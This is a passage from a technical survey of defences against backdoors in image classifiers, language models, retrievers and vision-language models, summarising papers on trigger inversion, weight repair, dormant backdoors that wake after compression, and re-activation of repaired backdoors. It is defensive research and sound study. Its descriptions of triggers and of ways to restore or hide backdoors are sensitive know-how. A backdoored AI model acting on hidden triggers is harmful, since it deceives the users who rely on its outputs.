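The second inequality is an assumption that holds for a sticker in the corner but can fail for a faint Hello Kitty image that covers every pixel. The search may still find a smaller patch that activates the same backdoor, but that patch may not be unusually small.

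Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoid assuming a particular form of trigger. Their method, BTI-DBF, first works out which of the network's internal features it needs for clean images. Let $h(x)$ be the features of image $x$, and $k$ the final layers that turn them into a label. The defender looks for a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that solves

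$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(k(h(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - L\big(k(h(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the classification error. The features selected by $m$ should be enough to classify clean images, and the rest should be useless for that. Any backdoor features are probably among the rest.

The defender then trains a generator $G$ that alters images slightly, so that the needed features stay the same and the others change as much as possible:

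$$\min_G \sum_x \Big( \lVert (h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot m\rVert - \lVert (h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\rVert \Big).$$

A limit on the distance between an image $x$ and the generator's output $G(x)$ keeps the changes small. The defender uses the generator's images in place of triggered ones and retrains the model to give them their true labels. One search covers all classes. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, less than a third of the time the fastest alternative took.

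A single round often leaves much of the backdoor in place, so Xu and colleagues alternate between retraining the model and updating the generator. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 21.54% to 1.36% for BadNets, from 31.79% to 7.92% for Blended, and from 42.31% to 5.02% for BPP. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points across all six attacks.

The same generator can also be used to train an input purifier, a second network that learns to undo the generator's changes, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of purification. The purifier had a lower average ASR than the repaired model (1.9% against 3.5%), but it reduced CA by 4.1 points. Both methods require the weights, so even the purifier doesn't help a user with only black-box access.

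### Distillation

Neural attention distillation (NAD) repairs the model using a second copy. The defender first fine-tunes this copy, called the teacher, on clean data. The defender then fine-tunes the backdoored model, called the student, to make its internal activity resemble the teacher's.

The teacher also starts out with the backdoor. If the first round of fine-tuning fails to weaken it, learning from the teacher will do little to remove the backdoor from the student.

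### Why the type of trigger still matters

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) compared these methods on CIFAR-10, giving each one 5% of the training data as clean images. The table lists ASR for five of the paper's seven attacks. The last column shows the paper's own method, D3.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD | D3 |
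|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 57.13 | 1.27 | 2.14 | 0.74 |
| InputAware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 99.26 | 99.92 | 97.69 | 0.22 |
| LF | 99.28 | 78.44 | 98.97 | 1.41 | 47.83 | 1.31 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 1.09 | 7.53 | 22.98 | 0.04 |

The two faint overlays, Blended and LF, are the hardest for the older methods. Neural Cleanse left both CA and ASR unchanged for Blended and for SIG's stripes, which suggests that it found no outlier and changed nothing. LF's pattern also covers the whole image, yet Neural Cleanse removed it, so a trigger's large size does not always prevent the search from finding it.

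Xu and colleagues got almost the opposite result. In their trials, Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers identified the right class every time for Blended, but only 16% of the time for WaNet. However, they counted which label the reconstructed triggers produced most often and did not check whether one of the triggers was unusually small, and a method can pass the first test but fail the second.

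Plain fine-tuning fails for a different reason. Wei and colleagues drew a straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_0$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, and measured the model's behaviour at points along it,

$$\theta(s) = \theta_0 + s\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

Between $s=0$ and $s=1$, the error on clean images fell, but for three of the four attacks tested, the model still assigned the attacker's label to triggered images. Beyond $s=1$, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because a model that already classifies clean images well has little error to correct.

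Their mathematical explanation assumes that the attacker trained the backdoor to a minimum of its own error, $L_b$. Near a minimum, the error grows with the square of the distance:

$$L_b(\theta(s)) - L_b(\theta_0) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top} H\, (\theta_1-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ describes the curvature at $\theta_0$. Going twice as far does four times as much damage to the backdoor. But a minimum can also be flat in some directions, and moving along one of those would do nothing.

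This explains how fine-tuning can fail, but not why it fails for Blended and works for BadNets. One possible reason is that Blended's trigger covers the whole image, which gives the network enough evidence to detect it even after small changes to the weights.

SIG also covers the whole image, and plain fine-tuning cut its ASR from 98.27% to 2.37%. Fine-tuning probably worked because the model had been trained without any clean images of the target class, which left an obvious error to correct. SIG adds its stripes only to that class, and the attacker poisoned 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes, so every training image of the class had stripes. CA was only 84.48% before fine-tuning and rose to 90.80% afterward.

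#### Moving away from the attacker's weights

D3 deliberately moves the weights as far as it can while the model still classifies clean images well. It minimises

$$-\lVert \theta_s - \theta_{0,s}\rVert + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the weights of the fully connected layers. The first term rewards distance, and the second penalises the model only when its error on clean images exceeds $\epsilon$. D3 also keeps the overall size of $\theta_s$ fixed. Otherwise the model could gain distance by multiplying all these weights by ten, which would hardly change any label.

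The five models in the table appear to be the same downloaded models that Li and colleagues used for BDFirewall, since the CA values reported without a defence differ by at most 0.01 points. On these attacks, D3 averages a CA of 92.3% and an ASR of 0.5%, while BDFirewall averages 87.2% and 3.4%. A user who has the weights and suitable clean images therefore has good reason to try repair first.

Rankings of repair methods are less reliable than such figures suggest. After repair with NAD, the Blended attack had an ASR of 97.69% in Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, but 3.29% in Xu and colleagues'. Both teams used 5% of the training data, but their backdoored models and fine-tuning details differed, and these differences evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

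### Backdoors that wake after compression

Users often compress a model before running it on a phone or in a car. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer possible values, and pruning removes some of them. An attacker can choose weights so that the backdoor appears only afterwards. If $f_Q$ is the compressed version of $f$, then for a triggered image $x'$ with true label $y$,

$$f(x') = y, \qquad f_Q(x') = y_t.$$

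Testing the downloaded model with the real trigger would not reveal a backdoor that pruning activates. In one example, pruning half of a model's weights raised the attack success rate from 0.40% to 99.99%.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a three-stage repair for both ordinary backdoors and these dormant ones.

The first stage identifies the attacker's target class. The defender trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This suppresses the ordinary neurons more than the backdoor's, so the class that the damaged model predicts most often is probably the target. Yang and colleagues report that this method found the right class in every test.

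The second stage works on logits, the scores that a network gives each class before it picks the highest. Let $z_c$ be the score of the suspected class. For clean images of other classes, the defender adds the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j + 3\Big),$$

which is zero only if another class leads by at least 3. If a picture of a frog scores 9 for "frog" and 7 for the suspected class "truck", the penalty is 1, and training pushes the two scores further apart. A trigger or a rounding error then has to raise the score for "truck" by more to change the label. A second, weaker penalty keeps the true class ahead of its closest rival, and the defender temporarily stops training the model to recognise trucks.

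In the last stage, the defender finds the inputs to the final layer whose connections to the suspected class changed most, removes those inputs, and fine-tunes the model so that it recognises real trucks again.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% clean data, this cut the average ASR of nine ordinary attacks from 96.80% to 0.53% and lowered CA by half a point. The average ASR was 24.64% after Fine-Pruning and 23.15% after NAD. The next table gives ASR after compression for three dormant backdoors. Two of them activate after quantisation, and the attacker trained the second of these using a clean teacher model. EFRAP is a defence made specifically for quantisation.

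| Backdoor wakes after | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | EFRAP | Logit-Margin Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 99.73 | 84.00 | 1.12 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Quantisation, with teacher | 99.58 | 8.52 | 19.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Pruning | 99.99 | 83.01 | 27.34 | 99.38 | 1.54 |

The margin of 3 alone does not explain these results. In a deliberately difficult test with a low learning rate, the main penalty alone left BadNets with an ASR of 42.77% at a margin of 2 and 35.97% at a margin of 5. Adding the second penalty at a margin of 10 reduced the ASR to 0.69%. The method assumes a single target class, so it is unclear how it would handle an all-to-all attack.

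### How much clean data a repair needs

With ten clean images, Logit-Margin Repulsion cut ASR to about 0.5% for both BadNets and LIRA. More images mainly improved clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern for D3 with 1% to 10% of the training data. D3 stopped the attacks even with 1%, but clean accuracy fell because a model that moves far from its original weights has to relearn part of its task from the few images available.

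The images don't have to be real. When Wei and colleagues replaced D3's clean data with 2,500 pictures from a diffusion model, the results hardly changed:

| Attack | Real images, CA / ASR | Generated images, CA / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.77 / 0.74 | 90.42 / 1.11 |
| Blended | 92.29 / 0.22 | 92.16 / 0.20 |
| WaNet | 93.31 / 0.04 | 92.85 / 0.04 |

However, these pictures closely imitate CIFAR-10. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan would need a generator that can already produce such scans, and training one would take more data than repairing the classifier.

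### Whether a repaired model stays clean

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor might still be in the weights, and a slightly different trigger or a little more training could bring it back. Two studies from 2024 tested this possibility.

#### Changing the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of the backdoor was left. They picked out the neurons that react most to the trigger, and compared their activity on triggered images in three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and one that never had a backdoor. If $S_r$ is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model in one layer, and $S_c$ the similarity between the clean and the backdoored model, that layer's score is

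$$\frac{S_r - S_c}{1 - S_c}.$$

A model like the clean one scores 0, and an unrepaired model scores 1. With $S_r = 0.8$ and $S_c = 0.4$, the score is 0.67. The average score over all layers stayed high for many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for models repaired with FST, which resets the last layer. FST seems to cut the connection between the backdoor's features and the label while leaving the features in place.

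Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small change to the trigger, the same for every image, that would make it work again. They let each pixel value change by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 levels out of 255. An attacker who could see the repaired weights raised the average ASR to between 85% and 98%, depending on the repair. An attacker who could only query the model for its scores, up to 10,000 times per image, reached 43% to 75%. The average for Neural Cleanse was already 57% before these attacks, because it had left four of the seven backdoors untouched. These included the LF and WaNet backdoors, which it had mostly removed in Wei and colleagues' tests.

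Small changes to an image can also cause a model that never had a backdoor to misclassify it, so the comparison with clean models is necessary. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the same attack on both kinds of model.

| Dataset | Weights visible: clean model | Repaired model | Queries only: clean model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
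| Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success is unrelated to the old backdoor. When the attacker could only query the model, the attack's success rate was just three points higher on repaired models than on clean ones. Tiny ImageNet provides much stronger evidence that the old backdoor contributes, since the attack succeeded far more often on repaired models than on clean ones.

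As a countermeasure, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to each query, but noise large enough to weaken the attack also greatly reduced clean accuracy. For FST, noise of up to 5% of the pixel range resulted in an attack success rate of 58.17% and a clean accuracy of 67.15%. Denoising the image afterwards, as SampDetox does, might preserve more accuracy.

#### Retraining with a handful of triggered images

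Min, Qin and colleagues used a test with a much clearer control in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five more rounds on 1,000 images. Only a few of these images carried the trigger and the attacker's label (five for BadNets, one for Blended and two for LC), so that a clean model would not learn the backdoor. The table shows ASR before and after this retraining.

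| Model | BadNets | Blended | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Repaired by FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| Repaired by BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Repaired by PAM | 1.14 → 3.90 | 1.67 → 2.69 | 4.92 → 8.31 |

Five images fully restored the BadNets backdoor in models that had seemed almost free of it, but had no effect on a clean model. This is good evidence that the repairs had not fully removed the backdoor. It returned less consistently in ResNet-50, a larger network, where the BadNets ASR rose only to 17.94% after one of the repair methods.

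Retraining is a realistic danger for a user who repairs a model and later adapts it with outside data. For attackers who can't influence that data, Min and colleagues trained a network to make small changes to triggered images, with the same effect as retraining. The changes raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 66 points on average and hardly affected clean models. However, to train the network as they describe, the attacker needs a copy of the repaired model to retrain. When the researchers made the changes for one repair method and used them against others, ASR averaged 32.1%.

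#### A repair that lasts longer

The fourth row of the table shows that a lasting repair is possible if the defender knows the real trigger. BTI-DBF follows the same procedure with reconstructed triggers and fails, so the reconstruction must miss part of what the model has learned.

To find out what the successful repair did differently, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. Most repairs had left the weights close to the backdoored ones, so ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share passed about 80%.

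Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), corrects the model as if it were closer to the backdoor than it is. With $W_0$ for the backdoored weights and $W$ for the current ones, each step first moves back towards the backdoor,

$$\tilde W = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert},$$

and then works out how $\tilde W$ should change to classify clean images and BTI-DBF's reconstructed ones correctly. PAM applies that change to $W$. At $\tilde W$ the backdoor is still partly active, so there is an error to correct even when $W$ itself seems clean.

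After retraining, PAM's average ASR was below 5% for every CIFAR-10 network in the main tests, and CA was about two points lower than before the repair. Min and colleagues write that the average was under 4.5% on all three datasets, but their results show an average of 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, with 14.26% for ISSBA. They set the step size $\rho$ to 0.9 for BadNets and LC and to 0.5 for Blended and ISSBA, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing the largest $\rho$ that keeps CA above a set level, and found that results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3.

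Yang and colleagues present the pruning in Logit-Margin Repulsion as another safeguard against relapse, since it cuts the connections that the backdoor used. The pruning keeps the backdoor from returning while the method fine-tunes the model on clean images. Retraining on triggered images is a harder test, and FST's relapse shows why cutting connections near the output may not be enough to stop the backdoor from returning.

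## Purifying language and vision-language models

Text is much harder to clean than images, so recent defences for language models mostly repair the weights. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after a little noise is added to every pixel, but even the smallest change to a sentence swaps or removes a whole word. Removing "not" from a film review, for example, can reverse its meaning.

### Visible and hidden triggers in text

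Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four attacks in *DUP*, with triggers ranging from an odd word to a writing style. The table gives an example of how each could alter the review "The plot is dull."

| Attack | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A rare word | The plot cf is dull. |
| AddSent | A fixed extra sentence | I watch this 3D movie. The plot is dull. |
| Synbkd | A sentence structure | When you watch it, the plot is dull. |
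| Stylebkd | The style of the Bible | Lo, the plot is dull and wearieth the soul. |

A reader might notice the first two, but the last two are ordinary, correct English. Removing them would require rewriting the sentence.

ONION, an older input purifier for text, deletes words that seem out of place. In Hu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the ASR after ONION was 23% to 39% for BadNets, depending on the model, and 73% to 100% for the other three attacks. The extra sentence gets past ONION even though a person would spot it, probably because each word fits the words around it.

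A text purifier could in principle copy BDFirewall's order by deleting odd words, then odd sentences, and then paraphrasing the rest. None of three recent text defences does this. DUP detects suspicious inputs and then retrains the model. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights without looking for a trigger. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches only for trigger words.

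### DUP, which detects triggered texts and unlearns them

DUP checks the texts a model receives in use. It needs the model's weights and a small set of clean texts. For each text $x$, it reads the features $f_i(x)$, the numbers that layer $i$ produces, and calculates two scores.

One score is the distance from clean text. Let $c_i$ be the average of the clean features at layer $i$, $\Sigma_i$ their covariance, and $d = f_i(x) - c_i$ the gap between the text and that average. The squared distance is then

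$$M_i^2 = d^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,d.$$

DUP uses only the three layers that best separate the classes on clean text, because early layers mix triggered and clean texts together.

The other score describes how the features change from one layer to the next. DUP puts the differences $f_{i+1}(x)-f_i(x)$ into a matrix and computes its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much the features change in each of several independent directions. The score is $s_1/\sum_j s_j$. For singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 it is 0.6, and for 3, 3, 2 and 2 it is 0.3. A high score means that one direction dominates, which a trigger may cause. DUP adds the two scores with fixed weights and flags a text if the total exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean texts also exceed.

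The flagged texts then serve as training data for the repair. DUP freezes the backdoored model as a teacher and trains a copy, the student, to disagree with it on those texts. This is NAD in reverse. The loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{student}(x')\,\Vert\,\text{teacher}(x')\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{student}(x),\,y\big),$$

where $x'$ is a flagged text, $x$ is a clean text with label $y$, KL measures how much the two predictions differ, and CE is the ordinary classification error. Without the second term, the backdoor disappeared but the model became useless. Without the first, the backdoor survived.

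DUP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save computing time. LoRA freezes each weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, using thin matrices of width 8 reduces the number of weights to train from 9 million to 48,000.

#### Results

Hu and colleagues tested two older language models, BERT and BART, and two newer ones with 3 billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Across three datasets, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered texts on average and flagged 5.9% of clean ones, while the best competing method missed 32.5% of triggered texts. The next table shows ASR after purification on SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model labels positive or negative, with DUP's clean accuracy in brackets.

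| Attack | BERT, ONION | BERT, DUP | Llama, ONION | Llama, DUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 38.93 | 1.64 (88.96) | 23.25 | 1.43 (91.98) |
| AddSent | 93.75 | 0.22 (90.17) | 83.99 | 0.00 (90.06) |
| Stylebkd | 83.63 | 5.81 (90.06) | 99.89 | 0.00 (90.61) |
| Synbkd | 90.68 | 5.48 (89.13) | 98.68 | 0.66 (90.23) |

The two hidden triggers are still the hardest to remove from BERT, but the differences are small. The detector missed 44% of BERT's Synbkd texts, yet the repair cut ASR to 5.48%. Unlearning apparently doesn't need every example of a trigger.

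DUP's clean accuracy was lowest on Qwen, at 83.53% for AddSent. The comparison doesn't include the models' accuracy without a defence, so it is unclear how much DUP reduced accuracy.

SST-2 is also an easy case for this loss function. The loss trains the student to avoid the teacher's answer on triggered texts, but doesn't reward the correct answer. Because SST-2 has only two classes, avoiding the attacker's label always gives the true label, so a low ASR means a high PA. On AG's News, another of the datasets, there are four topics, so the student could avoid the attacker's label and still choose a wrong topic.

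DUP also depends on receiving texts that contain the trigger. If the attacker has not yet used the trigger, every flagged text is a false alarm, and the student learns to disagree with the teacher on clean text.

### Plato's Form, a repair that a service could reuse

Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPurify for a company that repairs models its customers send in. The company does not know the trigger, the attacker's goal or the task, but it must have the clean base model the supplier started from. The method has four steps and is based on the observation that different backdoors change a model's weights in partly similar ways.

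**Simulating attacks.** The company fine-tunes the base model twice on the same public dataset, once with a known backdoor attack and once without. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives a backdoor vector, $v = \theta_b - \theta_c$. The subtraction cancels most of what both models learned about the task. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights instead of the clean model's, clean accuracy on Emotion, a dataset of short texts labelled by feeling, fell below 25% for all four attacks.

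**Choosing a prototype.** For each dataset, ProtoPurify averages the backdoor vectors into a prototype. Given a suspicious model with weights $\theta'$, it calculates the change from the base model, $w = \theta' - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and picks the prototype closest in direction to $w$.

To find the affected layers, ProtoPurify then compares $w$ with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is steady in the lower layers and then rises sharply, at layer 4 for Emotion and layer 6 for SST-2 in one test. ProtoPurify doesn't change the layers below that point because they handle basic features of language.

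**Shrinking the backdoor.** For each weight matrix in the remaining layers, singular value decomposition splits the change $\Delta W$ into simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad c_i = \big|\langle \Delta P,\, a_i b_i^{\top}\rangle\big|.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of a component, $\Delta P$ is the matching part of the prototype, and $c_i$ measures how well the component aligns with $\Delta P$. If $c_i$ is unusually high, ProtoPurify replaces $\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a strength of 5 becomes 0.5. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 worked best, and clean accuracy collapsed above 1.

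#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion on five classification datasets. They never used a prototype built from the dataset under test. The table shows their results averaged over the five datasets. Among the attacks, CBA needs several triggers at once, BadEdit plants its backdoor by editing the weights directly, and VPI responds to a topic rather than to particular words.

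| Attack | Llama: CA before → after | Llama: ASR after | Mistral: CA before → after | Mistral: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.7 → 85.0 | 8.4 | 85.4 → 83.9 | 12.0 |
| CBA | 92.6 → 89.3 | 9.7 | 91.4 → 88.8 | 14.0 |
| BadEdit | 65.0 → 70.3 | 9.2 | 70.8 → 66.4 | 9.4 |
| VPI | 84.2 → 79.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 → 81.7 | 21.8 |

ASR was above 10% in 24 of the 40 tests and reached 33.1% in the worst, although the paper's abstract gives a figure below 10%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9.6 points, compared with the loss of less than 3% given in the abstract. The topic-based attack was the hardest to defend against on both models, so a hidden trigger can be a problem even for a defence that does not inspect the input.

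ProtoPurify did better on chat models, where it used prototypes from the classification tasks. It cut the ASR of three attacks on Llama from 59.5–99.0% to 6.5–8.5%. This is good evidence that the prototypes capture something common to different backdoors.

Once the prototypes exist, a repair takes 5 to 10 minutes, while methods that retrain each model can take hours. The company needs a new set of prototypes for each architecture. It would probably also have to treat every model it receives, because the backdoor signal does not reliably identify backdoored models. The signal averaged 0.49 in clean models and 0.54 in models with the CBA backdoor, a gap much smaller than the variation within either group. Treating clean models lowered their accuracy by 1.6 points on Emotion and 2.6 on SST-2.

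### Patronus, which searches for the trigger words

Patronus, by Zhao and colleagues, is for users who download a general language model and fine-tune it for their own task. Fine-tuning changes how the model represents a trigger but not the trigger word, so Patronus searches for words that have a suspicious effect. In a backdoored BERT model, the features of texts with the same trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 to each other and a similarity of 0.08 to those of clean texts. In a clean model, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.97.

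The search is harder than reconstructing an image trigger because a word cannot change gradually. A language model represents each word $w$ as a vector $e_w$, but most points between two such vectors aren't words. Patronus calculates which direction from the current candidate $t$ would reduce the search loss $L$, then jumps to the real word that lies furthest in that direction:

$$\tilde t = \arg\min_{w}\; (e_w - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t} L.$$

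After finding the triggers, Patronus blocks inputs that contain them and retrains the model to ignore them, much as Neural Cleanse does for images. Zhao and colleagues injected backdoors into 15 models. Patronus found at least one trigger in 98.3% of the backdoored DeBERTa models and in all the others. It found nearly all triggers that were a single token (the unit of text that a model processes), but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were longer words split into several tokens.

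Retraining BERT on film reviews cut the attack success rate of POR-2 from 99.55% to 10.16%, close to the 8.02% for a clean model. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. Patronus does not protect against triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a style, because they contain no trigger word to find.

### Search retrievers and the overwrite-then-unlearn method

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies retrievers, the networks that find documents for an AI search agent. Its backdoored retriever returns unhelpful documents when a question contains the word "author". A filter for odd words would miss this trigger because "author" is an ordinary word, and deleting it from "Who is the author of this book?" would make the question meaningless.

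The study scores the agent's answers by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The overwrite-then-unlearn tests used a second backdoored retriever, which promotes a particular document.

| Retriever and treatment | F1, clean | F1, triggered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
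| First backdoor, no defence | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.37 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 |
| Pruning 30% of weights, then fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 |
| Second backdoor, no defence | 57.04 | 28.07 | 28.97 |
| Overwrite-then-unlearn, many documents | 53.64 | 27.54 | 26.10 |
| Overwrite-then-unlearn, one document | 55.96 | 25.99 | 29.97 |

Fine-tuning and pruning did not help, even though Xu and colleagues used 27,500 clean examples and trained for up to 30 rounds. Both methods left gaps of 23 to 24 points on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

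In overwrite-then-unlearn, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. If both backdoors depend on the same weights, removing the second should also damage the first. Xu and colleagues adapted BPO, a version designed for image tasks, to a retriever. In one variant, the defender's trigger led each query to a different wrong document, and in the other it led every query to the same document. They unlearned the new backdoor by training the retriever to return the right documents again and penalising large weights.

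The method removed the defender's backdoor but not the attacker's. In the one-document variant, the chosen document ranked first for all 512 test queries after overwriting and for none after unlearning, but triggered F1 did not improve. In the other variant, the gap between clean and triggered F1 narrowed only because clean F1 fell.

A defender who checks the repair with the known trigger would thus get a perfect result from a retriever that is still backdoored. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker can use a similar procedure to make a backdoor harder to detect. They leave open whether a version designed for retrievers would work better.

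### ZIP on a vision-language model

A vision-language model turns a picture into image tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's question. An image purifier can clean the picture first. *BadToken* tested one such purifier, ZIP, on LLaVA in an image captioning task. One attack replaced a word in the caption, changing "dog" to "cat", and the other added a sentence containing a web address. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after ZIP.

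| Trigger | Replaced word | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99 → 66 | 100 → 100 |
| Noise | 80 → 71 | 41 → 35 |
| Watermark | 94 → 39 | 96 → 37 |
| Logo | 98 → 22 | 100 → 35 |

ZIP did far worse here than it did against the small patches in Shi and colleagues' tests on classifiers. It was better at stopping logos and watermarks, but at least a fifth of those attacks still succeeded. Each figure comes from only about 100 pictures, though most of the differences between triggers are too large to be due to chance.

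ZIP also made the model backdoored with the noise trigger replace the word in more clean pictures. The rate rose from 56% before purification to 73% after, perhaps because the restoration leaves traces that resemble the trigger.

Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 clean examples soon stopped the added sentence, but the word replacement still worked 90% of the time after five rounds.

### PurMM, which blanks out the tokens that draw too much attention

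*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found the same weakness in ZIP with a different trigger, a small black square in the centre of the picture. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, LLaVA still had an ASR of 74.91% after ZIP and 92.17% after SampDetox. The paper's own method removes the trigger after the model has turned the picture into tokens.

PurMM uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token. In a backdoored model, the tokens under the trigger get far too much attention, especially in the deeper layers. For image token $j$ in a layer with attention matrix $A$ and $T$ tokens in total, the average attention from the tokens that can see it is

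$$v_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} A_{ij}.$$

In each layer, PurMM sorts the image tokens into groups by this value and marks the tokens in the group with the highest average. It keeps a mark from the first half of the layers only if the same token or an adjacent one is also marked in the second half. Finally, it sets the marked tokens to zero and runs the model again.

PurMM leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internal attention, so a customer with black-box access cannot use it. The table shows clean performance and ASR for two models. IconQA contains questions about diagrams, and Flickr30k is a captioning task whose clean score measures similarity to human captions.

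| Model and task | No defence | ZIP | PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 87.26 / 99.55 | 73.53 / 74.91 | 84.63 / 0.84 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 82.30 / 84.40 | 78.39 / 67.57 | 80.07 / 4.04 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.23 / 83.00 | 54.54 / 20.30 | 66.22 / 5.40 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.92 / 97.47 | 74.67 / 72.43 | 90.33 / 8.53 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 97.21 / 93.07 | 94.70 / 76.61 | 93.94 / 31.52 |
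| InternVL, Flickr30k | 47.84 / 85.50 | 33.81 / 33.70 | 46.19 / 27.30 |

On LLaVA, PurMM stops nearly all the attacks and usually recovers the right answer. Its PA on ScienceQA is 83.94%, compared with 23.15% for ZIP. PurMM is much less reliable on InternVL, where almost a third of the attacks on IconQA still succeed.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss on clean pictures to the information that the removed tokens carried. PurMM does not test whether a trigger is present. It removes the group of tokens with the highest attention from every picture, so a clean picture also loses tokens, and these may show what the question is about.

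Like BDMAE, the method is meant for local triggers. It also worked against a single-pixel trigger and a logo, with attack success rates of 0.45% and 5.80%, respectively. A faint pattern over the whole picture might not concentrate attention on a few tokens, and removing every token it touches would leave the model with no image tokens to answer from.

### InverTune, which repairs CLIP

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues) repairs the weights of CLIP, a model that many vision-language systems use to read images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, which give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Neural Cleanse tries every possible target, but a defender can't do that with CLIP because the caption can be any text.

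InverTune, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, first finds the target indirectly. It computes one small change that, when added to any picture, makes CLIP choose a wrong caption. The change isn't aimed at any particular caption, but in a backdoored model it tends to push pictures towards the attacker's target, because the backdoor has made that mistake the easiest one. InverTune therefore picks the label $y$ whose share of the predictions grows most:

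$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{changed}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

If CLIP labels 1% of clean pictures "mushroom" but 60% of the changed ones, "mushroom" is probably the target.

InverTune then reconstructs a trigger as a mask and a pattern, the same form as a BadNets patch. The trigger should move images towards the target caption while covering little of each image and changing its appearance and features as little as possible.

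The last step looks for the layers, and then the neurons, that react most to the reconstructed trigger. InverTune retrains only those neurons, with the loss

$$L = \sum_{i} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(\tilde x)\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{sim}_{\text{new}}(x,y) - \mathrm{sim}_{\text{old}}(x,y)\big)^2,$$

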